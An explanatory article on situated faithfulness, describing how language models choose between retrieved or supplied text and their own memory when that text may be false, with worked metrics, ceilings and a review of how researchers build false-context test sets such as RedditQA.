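# Situated faithfulness: how language models should answer when the supplied text may be true or false

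## How a language model answers from memory and from supplied text

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. One is its memory, which is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The other is text supplied with the question, such as a web page, a company document, the output of a search tool or a note the user has pasted in. This text may be true or false. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *situated faithfulness* for the ability to answer correctly in both cases, using the text when it is right and relying on memory when the text is wrong.

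Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years. The answer is Chicago, where Richard J. Daley was mayor from 1955 to 1976. (His son, Richard M. Daley, was also mayor of Chicago, for 22 years, so confusing the two men doesn't change the answer.) The model answered "Chicago" when given only the question. They then gave it a document that listed Daley as a former mayor of Philadelphia.

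### What training stores

The model learns the fact about Daley from its training text, without an engineer entering it. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in ordinary text. Some words are removed from a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth, the model predicts them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct words more likely. After enough sentences like this, and some practice on questions and answers, the model can give Roosevelt's birth date when asked, even though it has no table in which to look it up. Researchers call the knowledge stored in the parameters *parametric memory*.

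To measure how well T5 answers from memory, Roberts and colleagues asked it questions with no accompanying text. They compared this to a closed-book exam, as opposed to an open-book exam, where a system may look things up. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz-league questions, T5's closed-book accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly with no text to read) was 29.1% with 220 million parameters and 50.1% with 11 billion. By 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, reached 90.7% on the TriviaQA questions that Huang and colleagues used, but only 39.0% on ClashEval, a set of questions from several domains.

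How well a model remembers a fact depends heavily on how often the training text repeats it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each quiz question, the documents in several models' training data that mention both the question's subject and its answer (for example, Dante and Florence). The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand. To check whether rare facts are just harder, they also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which is decent evidence that repetition itself helps a model remember.

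The pattern persists in newer models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from 2025, notes that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents repeat it, while another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The paper's lower bound on the rate of made-up answers depends on the share of questions that the training data answers exactly once. Daley ran one of America's largest cities for two decades, so many documents mention him, as they do Einstein. Far fewer mention the mayor of a small town, and a model asked who holds that office may well produce a plausible name anyway. Roberts and colleagues had already seen T5 do this when it was unsure. They also pointed out that there was no direct way to correct or remove a particular fact once training had spread it over the parameters.

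### What a model can read

*Context* is everything in the input except the question. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists user instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs among the sources of context. Reading a document does not change the model's parameters. The document influences the answer while it is in the input, and a new conversation starts without it.

The most common way to supply context automatically is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced it under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Such a system would handle the Daley question as follows.

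1. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages and puts them into a searchable index. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, in 21 million passages of about 100 words.
2. The question comes in, and a search component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. In the original system one network turns each passage into a list of numbers, another does the same for the question, and passages whose numbers line up best with the question's come out on top. Here that would mean passages about the Daleys and about long-serving mayors.
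3. The system places the best few passages in the model's input next to the question, usually with an instruction to use them.
4. The model writes an answer.

Lewis and colleagues expressed the last steps as a probability. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer and $z$ for a passage. Then, in the simpler of their two versions,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

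The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, which grows with the quality of the match. The second is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the question and that passage. The sum runs over the $k$ best passages. Many later systems drop the weighting and put the passages in front of the question.

Neither factor measures the chance that the passage is true. Lewis and colleagues trained the system on correct answers, which puts some indirect pressure on the retriever to favour useful passages. But the system ranks passages for a new question only by how well they match it, and a fluent page about Mayor Daley of Philadelphia matches the Daley question about as well as a page about Mayor Daley of Chicago.

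Retrieval does not stop a model from using its memory. On one set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues still gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained it, so some of what it wrote must have come from its parameters.

### Why systems retrieve, and how false text gets in

Retrieval makes up for weaknesses in parametric memory. It helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need on the order of a quadrillion parameters to do well on these from memory, whereas a retriever has to find only one good document. Retrieval also gives the model access to private material that was not in its training data, such as a firm's contracts or a patient's file, and it helps with recent facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RAG as moving memorisation from the weights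 to a searchable index, which an operator can update without retraining the model.

Lewis and colleagues tested that last advantage on 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each post, using an index built from either the 2016 or the 2018 Wikipedia. With the matching index, it correctly named about 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. When they asked for the 2018 leaders using the 2016 index, accuracy fell to 4%. Swapping the index therefore updates the system's answers, but keeping an old one makes nearly all its answers wrong where the facts have changed.

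Stale pages are only one source of false text. Web pages also contain honest mistakes and copied misinformation, and some people plant false pages on purpose. A malicious or compromised tool can return disinformation. Users also make errors in the notes they type and the documents they upload. Lewis and colleagues conceded at the outset that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adds that two sources can disagree because their perspectives differ, even when neither contains a simple error.

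Whether a model should trust supplied text over its memory depends partly on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) distinguishes static facts, which have one permanent answer, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which vary with viewpoint. The answer to "Who is the mayor of Chicago?" is temporal, so a recent page is probably more reliable than what the model learned months or years earlier. Daley's 21 years as mayor of Chicago are a static fact, so a document is not more reliable about them just because it is newer. If it says he was mayor of Philadelphia, someone has made a mistake or lied.

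Supplied text contradicts a model's memory less often in practice than the experiments might suggest. Augenstein reports that when her group compared passages from real searches with the synthetic ones in common test sets, such contradictions were rare in the real passages. A model that always followed its documents would therefore usually do well, which is part of why its failure when a document is false is easy to overlook.

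### When the two disagree

A model's *internal answer* is the one it gives with no context, and the *context answer* is the one the document supports. For Llama-3-8B and the Daley question, the internal answer is Chicago and the context answer is Philadelphia. A case where the two differ is a *knowledge conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), following an earlier taxonomy, calls this a context-memory conflict to distinguish it from contradictions between two retrieved documents and from inconsistencies in the model's memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer.

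Huang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write out its reasons before choosing an answer. The output correctly stated that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, then added that the model had no specific information about his time as mayor of any other city. It took the document's detail about Philadelphia and its history as a sign that the author had deep understanding, and chose Philadelphia. The model had the relevant fact in memory. Huang and colleagues remark that Daley's 21 years as mayor of Chicago are enough to answer the question, whether or not he was ever mayor of another city.

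The model should have trusted its memory in the Daley case, but memory can also be wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff from memory and supplied a convincing paragraph about his career. The producer was Otto Preminger, as stated in a passage that contradicted ChatGPT's memory, so here the model should follow the passage. On the surface the two cases look the same: a fluent passage and the model's memory give different names, and nothing indicates which is wrong. A fixed rule of always following the text, or always following memory, would therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

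### Where the problem came from

Early work addressed only one half of this. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal account of knowledge conflicts. They took passages containing the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. One edited passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany, which is correct. Across their tests, models trained to answer from passages gave the original answer up to 20% of the time on one training set and up to 75% on another, and often gave a third answer that was neither the original nor the replacement. Longpre and colleagues counted a return to memory as a failure, even when the remembered answer was true, because they wanted models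 that could keep up with a changing world, and a model that ignores an edited passage will probably ignore an updated one too.

Two years later Xie and colleagues found close to the opposite. Earlier work had edited single words, but they had ChatGPT write whole passages contradicting a model's internal answer, and they attributed the different result to the greater coherence of these passages. How often a model kept its internal answer also depended on what other text it was given. On questions about entities of varying fame, given two such passages and none supporting its internal answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of the cases in which it picked either answer, and GPT-4 in 8.9%. With one passage for each side, the figures rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. In the same year Wang and colleagues argued that a model should point out such conflicts and give both answers, leaving the choice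 to the user.

In October 2024, Huang and colleagues at Duke University set models a different target, which was to give the correct answer whether the context is true or false. They measured accuracy in each condition and published the work at ICLR 2025. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, which better models have since overtaken, but the problem remains. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, on questions that all five could reliably answer from memory, and added a document arguing for a wrong answer. On all but one of the test sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict.

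## The definition: accuracy under true and under false context

Llama-3-8B should have answered the question about Daley from memory, and ChatGPT should have answered the one about *The Cardinal* from the passage. To score a model on both kinds of question, an evaluator has to know, for each question, whether the text is right and whether the model would have been right without it. Huang and colleagues define situated faithfulness using these two facts.

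### The set-up

Let $q$ be a question and $c$ a context. A question-answering system $\mathcal{M}$ reads both and returns an answer, $a = \mathcal{M}(q, c)$. The system can be a language model alone or a larger program built around one. In either case, $\mathcal{G}$ denotes the language model. The internal answer is $a_{in} = \mathcal{G}(q)$, and the context answer is $a_c$.

The function $y(a)$ is 1 if the answer $a$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues score contexts the same way, so $y(c, q)$ is 1 if the context answer $a_c$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the Daley case, $a_{in}$ was right, so $y(a_{in}) = 1$. The document and the model's final answer both named the wrong city, so $y(c, q) = 0$ and $y(a) = 0$.

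A context counts as true or false based only on the answer it supports. A page that names Chicago is a true context for this question even if it gets Daley's dates wrong, while a page with the wrong city is a false context even if every other line is accurate. Huang and colleagues also assume that every context contains some answer to the question, so their definition doesn't cover a page about Chicago's parks that never mentions Daley.

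### Four cells and three targets

Since the context and the internal answer can each be right or wrong, every question falls into one of four cells.

| | Internal answer right | Internal answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Context right** | Both sources give the right answer | The model should follow the text (*The Cardinal*) |
| **Context wrong** | The model should rely on memory (Daley) | Neither source gives the right answer |

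Several later papers use a similar table. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) labels the cells TITE, FITE, TIFE and FIFE, for true or false internal and external knowledge. *ERA* (2026), which trains RAG systems to abstain when they lack the answer, calls the cells knowledge quadrants.

Huang and colleagues ask a model to maximise three conditional probabilities, each of them the chance of a correct final answer within one cell:

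- $\Pr(y(a)=1 \mid y(c,q)=1,\, y(a_{in})=1)$, when the context and the internal answer are both right. A model can still fail here, for instance by misreading a page that agrees with it.
- $\Pr(y(a)=1 \mid y(c,q)=1,\, y(a_{in})=0)$, when only the context is right. This probability is low for a stubborn model that keeps to its memory.
- $\Pr(y(a)=1 \mid y(c,q)=0,\, y(a_{in})=1)$, when only the internal answer is right. This one is low for a gullible model.

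They set no target for questions where both the context and the model's own answer are wrong. They reason that a wrong context can't help a model with a question it could not answer anyway, so there is no accuracy to maximise.

### Abstention when both sources are wrong

There is an obvious candidate for the right response in the empty cell, which is to abstain. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, make it an explicit target. They say a question lies within the system's knowledge if the model can answer it from memory or if at least one retrieved passage contains the answer. The model should answer every question of this sort and reply "I don't know" to all the others. (Their cells differ a little from those of Huang and colleagues, because a passage that fails to contain the answer may be irrelevant and not false.)

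Often, neither the model nor the supplied text has the answer. Sun and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question in three standard test sets and sorted the questions by what Llama-3-8B could answer. Neither source had the answer for 26% of the questions in TriviaQA, 32% in Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 42% in WebQuestions.

Their training examples for this cell mark "I don't know" as the preferred response and mark even the correct answer as one to avoid, on the grounds that rewarding a right answer without support would encourage guessing. But when only memory has the answer, the examples mark "I don't know" as too cautious.

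*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets an even stricter standard, under which the model may not answer from memory. Each question comes with two contexts, one that contains the key information and a minimally edited copy that lacks it. The model passes if it answers correctly from the first and abstains on the second. Suppose an evaluator deleted the city from a page about Daley. A model that still answered "Chicago" would fail, even though the answer is true, because the evaluator would take it as a sign that the model was answering from memory.

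The measures of Huang and colleagues give an abstention 0, the same as a confident wrong answer, while a guess that turns out to be right earns 1. A developer who tunes a model for this score alone therefore has a mild incentive to make it guess whenever it doesn't know, which is bad behaviour for a system that gives medical or legal information.

Leaving abstention out of the score has some merit, though. A score that credits abstention has to set the value of "I don't know" relative to a correct answer, and that value surely differs between trivia and questions about medication. The model also can't tell whether its own answer, the supplied text, both or neither is right, so pressure to abstain when neither is right will probably make it abstain on some questions it could have answered correctly. Plain accuracy avoids both problems by giving no credit for abstaining. This seems acceptable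 for studying how models choose between two sources, but much less so for deciding whether to deploy a model.

### The measures

The three targets require knowing the internal answer to each question. Huang and colleagues report two simpler numbers, which only require knowing whether the context was true. Accuracy given true contexts is

$$\text{Acc}_t = \Pr(y(a)=1 \mid y(c,q)=1)$$

and accuracy given false contexts is

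$$\text{Acc}_f = \Pr(y(a)=1 \mid y(c,q)=0).$$

The situated faithfulness score is their plain average:

$$\text{SF} = \frac{\text{Acc}_t + \text{Acc}_f}{2}.$$

They credit these measures to *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (Yu, Zhang and Feng, 2024). Yu and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered correctly 56.7% of the time with no added information, 88.8% with true information and 10.3% with untrue information. Averaging the last two figures gives an SF of 49.6%.

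### The ceilings

What is the best score a model could get? Let $k$ be its closed-book accuracy, $\Pr(y(a_{in})=1)$. Huang and colleagues ask every question twice, once with a true context and once with a false one, so the model's memory is right on the same share $k$ of questions in both conditions. Each accuracy is then a weighted average over two cells:

$$\text{Acc}_t = k\,p_{\text{both}} + (1-k)\,p_{\text{text}}$$

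$$\text{Acc}_f = k\,p_{\text{memory}} + (1-k)\,p_{\text{neither}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of final answers that are correct when both sources are right, $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share when only the text is right, and so on.

Nothing stops $\text{Acc}_t$ from reaching 100%, since the right answer is always in the text. For $\text{Acc}_f$, Huang and colleagues assume that false text never helps, which means $p_{\text{neither}} = 0$. The second term disappears and $\text{Acc}_f = k\,p_{\text{memory}}$. As $p_{\text{memory}}$ is at most 1,

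$$\text{Acc}_f \le k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SF} \le \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

The derivation also shows that the score still includes the neither-right cell, which had no target. This cell adds nothing to the numerator of $\text{Acc}_f$ and a share $1-k$ to the denominator. A model can therefore have a low $\text{Acc}_f$ because it follows false text or because it answers few questions correctly without the text, and $\text{Acc}_f$ alone doesn't show which.

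### An example with 100 questions

A hypothetical model can answer 60 of 100 questions from memory, so $k$ = 60%. It answers each question twice, once with a true context and once with a false one, for 200 answers. The figures below are invented.

| Context | Internal answer | Questions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 36 |
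| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

With true contexts, the model answers 58 + 34 = 92 questions correctly, so $\text{Acc}_t$ is 92%. With false contexts, it answers 36 correctly, so $\text{Acc}_f$ is 36%. SF is the average of the two, 64%. The ceiling is (100 + 60)/2 = 80%.

The 16 points between 64% and 80% correspond to 32 wrong answers out of 200. In two of these, the model failed to repeat an answer that both its memory and the text had right. In six it stuck to a wrong memory, and in 24 it gave up a right one, so its main weakness is gullibility. A different model could also score 64%, with an $\text{Acc}_t$ of 70% and an $\text{Acc}_f$ of 58%, but its main weakness would be ignoring good text. That model would need different treatment, which is why it is important to look at the two accuracies as well as their average.

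Abstention does not change any of these numbers. If the model replied "I don't know" to all 40 questions in the last row, SF would stay at 64%. Sun and colleagues use an accuracy measure that counts proper abstentions as correct, which would raise the model's score from 128 out of 200 (64%) to 168 (84%).

### Always obeying and always ignoring

Two trivial strategies serve as baselines for SF. A model that always follows the supplied text, and reads it perfectly, answers every question correctly with true contexts and incorrectly with false ones, so its SF is 50% regardless of its internal knowledge. A model that always ignores the text gives its internal answer every time, so both accuracies and SF equal $k$, which is 60% in the example.

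So ignoring the text beats obeying it whenever $k$ exceeds 50%. (This holds because the test contains as many false contexts as true ones, which few deployed systems do.)

Real results fall on the expected sides of this line. Averaged over the six test sets of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a closed-book accuracy of 70.8% but an SF of 53.9% under plain prompting, where the model gets the text and an instruction to use it. GPT-4o mini had 59.0% and 51.7%. Both would have scored higher without the documents. Llama-3-8B had a lower closed-book accuracy, 47.4%, and the text raised its score slightly, to 51.0%. The Llama 2 model that Yu and colleagues tested also fits the pattern, with a score of 56.7% without the text and 49.6% with it.

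Closed-book accuracy is exactly the situated faithfulness (SF) score of a system that discards its text. A method that scores below it does worse than no retrieval at all, even if it improves greatly on plain prompting. Huang and colleagues caution that closed-book accuracy does not measure situated faithfulness, which is right in the sense that a model with no text has no decision to make about whether to trust it.

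The example model, at 64%, beats the better of the two trivial strategies by four points out of a possible 20. In general the most a model can gain by choosing well between its sources is

$$\frac{1+k}{2} - \max\left(k, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{\min(k,\, 1-k)}{2}.$$

Let $k$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly without a document. The gain from perfect judgement over the better of two fixed policies, always trusting the document or always ignoring it, is largest when $k$ is 50%, at 25 points, and shrinks to zero as $k$ approaches 0 or 100%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o would score 90.7% by ignoring every document and 95.3% with perfect judgement. The difference comes entirely from the 28 of 300 questions it gets wrong on its own. Easy questions are therefore useful for testing whether false text fools a strong model, but not very useful for testing whether the model can also use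 true text to correct its mistakes.

### Separating judgement from knowledge

Because SF depends on $k$, a model's score can rise without any improvement in how it weighs text against memory. If the example model learned more facts, raising $k$ from 60% to 90%, while its success rate within each cell stayed the same, $\text{Acc}_t$ would rise to 95.5%, $\text{Acc}_f$ to 54% and SF from 64% to about 75%. But the score from ignoring the text would rise from 60% to 90%, so the model would go from four points above that strategy to about 15 below it.

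The original rates of Yu and colleagues avoid this. Huang and colleagues use a similar idea, but the formulas differ because Yu and colleagues also condition on the model's internal answer. Their truthful information acceptance rate (TA) is how often the final answer is correct when the model got the question wrong from memory and then saw true information. Their untruthful information resistance rate (UR) is how often the final answer is correct when the model got the question right from memory and then saw untrue information. TA is the text-only cell, $p_{\text{text}}$, and UR is the memory-only cell, $p_{\text{memory}}$. Their average is the disturbance adaptation rate (DA).

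In the example, TA is 34/40, or 85%, UR is 36/60, or 60%, and DA is 72.5%. All three stay the same when $k$ rises to 90%. A model that always obeys the context gets a TA of 100% and a UR of 0%, and one that always ignores it gets the reverse, so both get a DA of 50% for any $k$. A perfect model gets a DA of 100%. DA is a cleaner measure of judgement alone than SF.

DA also has drawbacks. It leaves out the cell where both sources are right, so it would not penalize a model for garbling those answers. It also rests on smaller samples. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, TA would depend on the 28 questions that the model missed from memory, so a single question would move it by more than three points. And a user who wants to know how often the system will be right cares about its knowledge as well as its judgement, which is an argument for SF.

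Another way to control for what a model knows is to keep only questions it can answer from memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports results on such a subset. On this subset, $k$ is 100% by construction, so $\text{Acc}_f$ and UR are equal, and a perfect model would score 100% on both. But these results can't show whether a model accepts correction, because the model already knows every answer.

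Papers can use the same label for different measures. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues report "Untruthful Resistance" (UR) scores for Llama-3-8B on RedditQA, their collection of questions paired with mistaken Reddit posts. The scores for those posts, 9.7%, 43.8% and 71.6% for three methods, are identical to the $\text{Acc}_f$ values in their main results. Closed-book accuracy on this set is 76.7%, so UR as Yu and colleagues define it could be noticeably higher. If every correct answer came from a question the model already knew, the 71.6% score would become about 93% under their definition.

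### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling on $\text{Acc}_f$ follows from an assumption that Huang and colleagues' results contradict on one test set, ClashEval. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly from memory, and 25.3% when given false contexts and a prompt warning that the document might be untrustworthy. Llama-3-8B went from 19.3% to 21.3% and GPT-4o from 39.0% to 40.6%, both under a rule that picks the internal answer when the model is confident in it and the context answer otherwise.

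The excesses are small, but chance in the choice of questions can't explain them, because the closed-book figure and the figure with false text come from the same 300 questions. GPT-4o mini got 60 questions right from memory and 76 right with false text, so it must have missed at least 16 from memory and then answered them correctly after reading something false. The minimum is six questions for Llama-3-8B and five for GPT-4o. Because the sample is small, the size of the excess might be quite different on another 300 questions.

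False text may sometimes help. A page that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening may still name its founder, and the name may help the reader recall the right year. A false answer can also narrow the options, by showing that the answer should be a percentage rather than a headcount, or by giving a suspicious reader one candidate to rule out. With four answer choices, ruling one out raises the chance that a blind guess is correct from one in four to one in three.

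This can't explain the results for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, though. The rule they used chooses between two finished answers, an internal answer written without the text and another written to agree with it. If the text is false, the answer that agrees with it should be wrong, so the rule should be right only when the internal answer is. Any accuracy above that of the internal answers must come from something else, such as the marking, the labels on the contexts, or a model that gave different internal answers on different runs.

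On ClashEval, Huang and colleagues marked leniently, counting a response as correct if the true answer appeared anywhere in it. A response that mentions both the true and the false answer passes. A wrong answer might also pass if it happens to contain the right string. For example, if the true figure is 20 and the false page has 200, the answer "200" contains "20".

The notation $a_{in}$ also treats the internal answer as fixed, but a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Sun and colleagues therefore sample several answers to each question and count it as known only if the share of correct answers passes a threshold. With only one answer per question, some questions that the model sometimes gets right will fall in the neither-right cell. This variation should lower the score about as often as it raises it, so it might explain an excess of five or six questions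 but is a less plausible explanation for 16.

GPT-4o mini also scored above 20.0% on ClashEval, between 20.3% and 23.0%, with several rules that choose between two finished answers. Recall prompted by the text can't explain those scores, so as a rough guess, marking, labels and variation between runs may well account for up to three of the 5.3 points. The rest could be real help from false text. The published averages don't settle this, but checking the 16 or more responses by hand would.

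It is probably no accident that the ceiling broke on ClashEval, where all three models knew least. From the weighted averages above, $\text{Acc}_f$ exceeds $k$ when

$$(1-k)\,p_{\text{neither}} > k\,(1-p_{\text{memory}}),$$

that is, when the model gains more questions in the neither-right cell than it loses to false text in the memory-only cell. If $k$ is 20%, the neither-right cell is four times as large, and getting 5% of it right makes up for losing 20% of the questions the model knew. If $k$ is 90%, the same 5% makes up for losing only about half a percent. The same leak could therefore be present on the other test sets without ever pushing $\text{Acc}_f$ over the line.

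A newer result exceeds closed-book accuracy by much more. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash 2,250 questions with deliberately corrupted text. It answered 63.0% correctly, compared with 44.7% closed-book, and the margin of error of about two points on each figure is too small to explain the gap. With clean text it scored 84.9%, so its SF, the average of the two scores with text, would be 74.0%, which is also above the supposed ceiling of 72.4%.

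Chen and colleagues suggest that many of their edits changed one claim in a passage but left other evidence for the right answer, and that their string matching may have counted partial or hedged answers as correct. They checked 200 of the corrupted passages by hand and found a real conflict in 92%, so defective passages could explain at most about eight of the 18 points. Leftover evidence and generous marking would then account for most of the gap. If leftover evidence is the main cause, many of these passages did not meet the definition of a false context, because a careful reader could still have found the right answer in them.

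## What counts as a false context

A text can be hard to label as false if it still contains evidence for the right answer, or if it misleads without being false. For example, it may be true of a different year, be irrelevant to the question, or support one side of a dispute. Models resist some kinds of misleading text much better than others, so a model's score depends on which kinds a test set counts as false.

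### Seven kinds of faulty text

The assumption by Huang and colleagues that every context answers the question fits some kinds of faulty text better than others.

| Kind | Question | What the text says | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Which city did Richard Daley lead for 21 years? | Philadelphia | Yes |
| Outdated | Who is prime minister of India? | A page from 2002 names Atal Bihari Vajpayee | Yes, as false |
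| Out-of-scope | How many people lived in Adams Township, Clinton County, Ohio, in 2010? | Adams Township in Coshocton County, Ohio, had 790 | Unclear |
| Irrelevant | Which city did Richard Daley lead for 21 years? | Tigers have striped coats | No |
| Insufficient | How much did Green Fields Co. raise in December 2018? | Other facts about 2018, but nothing on fundraising | No |
| Partly true | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | It is in Paris and made of wood | Yes, for one question at a time |
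| Disputed | Who invented radio? | Guglielmo Marconi | No, as there is no agreed answer |

The definition treats a lie and an expired fact alike, since both lead to a wrong answer. An operator would want to tell them apart, because filtering pages by date removes outdated facts but doesn't catch recent lies. Outdated pages are a particular worry in medicine. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) paired questions from Australian medicine leaflets with research abstracts from different years, and concluded that a close match between question and abstract is not enough to make a medical system reliable.

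Out-of-scope text is the hardest to classify because the context answer $a_c$ depends on how carefully someone reads it. Strictly speaking, the page about Coshocton County doesn't answer the question about Clinton County, so it falls outside the definition, like the page about tigers. But a hurried reader would take 790 as the answer, and the page would then count as a false context even though every sentence in it is true.

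The Green Fields question comes from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which uses it as an example of a system giving a wrong answer when it should have abstained. The wooden Eiffel Tower comes from a prompt in which Huang and colleagues ask a model to delete incorrect sentences. That passage is a true context for a question about the tower's location but a false one for a question about its material. It can't be classified as simply true or false for a request like "Describe the Eiffel Tower", because a good answer would have several parts and the passage gets only some of them right. Huang and colleagues leave long answers like this to future work, along with cases where several documents contradict each other.

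It can also be hard to tell disputed text from false text. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints a prompt that sorts conflicts among search results and separates opposing viewpoints from misinformation. In its example of misinformation, the prompt treats a source that answers Jerusalem as correct and one that answers Tel Aviv as incorrect. The question is presumably about Israel's capital, on which governments disagree.

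Plain falsehood may be one of the rarer problems in practice. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators labelled real search results by type of conflict and found conflicting opinions for 115 queries, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only five. The queries came from collections likely to provoke conflict, so these counts don't give rates for ordinary searches. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) looked mainly at passages retrieved to check claims. Half of these passages took no clear position or gave too little information, whereas synthetic test sets are always built on the assumption that the text is sufficient.

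The definition leaves out much of what a search returns, but its narrowness makes evaluation easier. When a text supports exactly one answer, the evaluator can usually tell whether the model followed it. If a model gives a wrong answer after reading a distracting passage about tigers, the error could come from the passage, the model's memory or a guess.

### Writing false text on purpose

False text already checked against a known right answer is scarce, so researchers mostly write their own. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, so that in one the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. Only the name differs from the original, so an evaluator can attribute a change in the model's answer to it. However, the rest of the passage may still point to Germany, so a model that ignores the passage might be relying on its memory or reacting to text that makes no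 sense.

Huang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o to write false text. For three of their test sets, they retrieved a web page for each question and checked whether it supported the right answer. They did this with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another. If the page didn't support the answer, GPT-4o wrote a passage that did. They then asked GPT-4o to modify the true passage so that it led to a wrong answer, and filtered out giveaways such as the words "fake" and "imaginary".

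A rewrite like this can adjust every sentence to fit the false answer, which makes it a harder test than a swapped name. But GPT-4o wrote all of these rewrites, and the filter only catches obvious signs. A model trained on them could learn to recognise patterns in GPT-4o's writing instead of checking facts. The rewrites also can't show how models react to mistakes people make unprompted.

### RedditQA and human error

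Huang and colleagues built RedditQA for this last purpose, starting from posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often make unchecked claims.

1. A claim detector, which is a model that picks out factual assertions, goes through summaries of the posts. The researchers drop posts without a significant factual claim.
2. GPT-4o judges whether the remaining claims may be inaccurate. For each one it considers wrong or uncertain, it writes a multiple-choice question that makes sense without the post. The options are the correct answer, a wrong answer and two plausible alternatives.
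3. A natural language inference model checks that the post supports the wrong answer.
4. Human annotators confirm that the post is wrong and look for an authoritative source for the right answer. They repair flawed questions where possible and discard the rest.

This left 226 questions, 176 for testing and 50 for development. One comes from a post claiming that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year. GPT-4o had generated a question about the number "based on the latest data", which would soon go out of date, so the annotators changed the period to 2010 to 2020 and widened the options into ranges. The correct option became 10,000 to 20,000. This label is only approximately right, because the attached evidence gives 20,022 for 2012–13 and 21,968 for 2016–17, but it is still the best answer because the other options are much further off.

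The annotators rejected a question about the price of storage upgrades for Apple's MacBook Air because the answer depends on the model, the country and the date. They had instructions to save as many posts as they could, so some borderline questions probably remain.

RedditQA uses real errors from Reddit posts, but GPT-4o helped choose them. If GPT-4o confidently makes the same mistake as a poster, the post never enters the dataset. RedditQA therefore probably contains too few of the mistakes that strong models also make, which would make those models, especially GPT-4o, look better at resisting human error than they are.

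Huang and colleagues tested whether it matters if a human or a machine wrote the false text by giving Llama-3-8B the same RedditQA questions with false text in different styles. Under plain prompting, the model answered 9.7% of questions correctly with the human posts and 11.4% with machine-edited versions of true passages, a difference of three questions out of 176. Style made a bigger difference. Accuracy was 3.4% with an encyclopedia-style page containing invented citations, 6.3% with the wrong answer reworded ten times, 9.7% with a single false sentence and 16.5% with an anecdote. When the model was prompted to reason about both answers before choosing, its accuracy with the human posts and the edited passages again differed by only about two points.

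So machine-edited text seems a reasonable stand-in for human error, at least for this one small model. A test set that uses only one style could still misrepresent how readily a model accepts false text.

### When the question is ambiguous

A context can also be mislabeled because the question is ambiguous. PopQA, another of the test sets, includes the question "Who directs Amy?" Several films have that title. Asif Kapadia directed the 2015 documentary about Amy Winehouse, and Vincent McEveety directed a 1981 Disney film. The original answer key lists the director of only one film.

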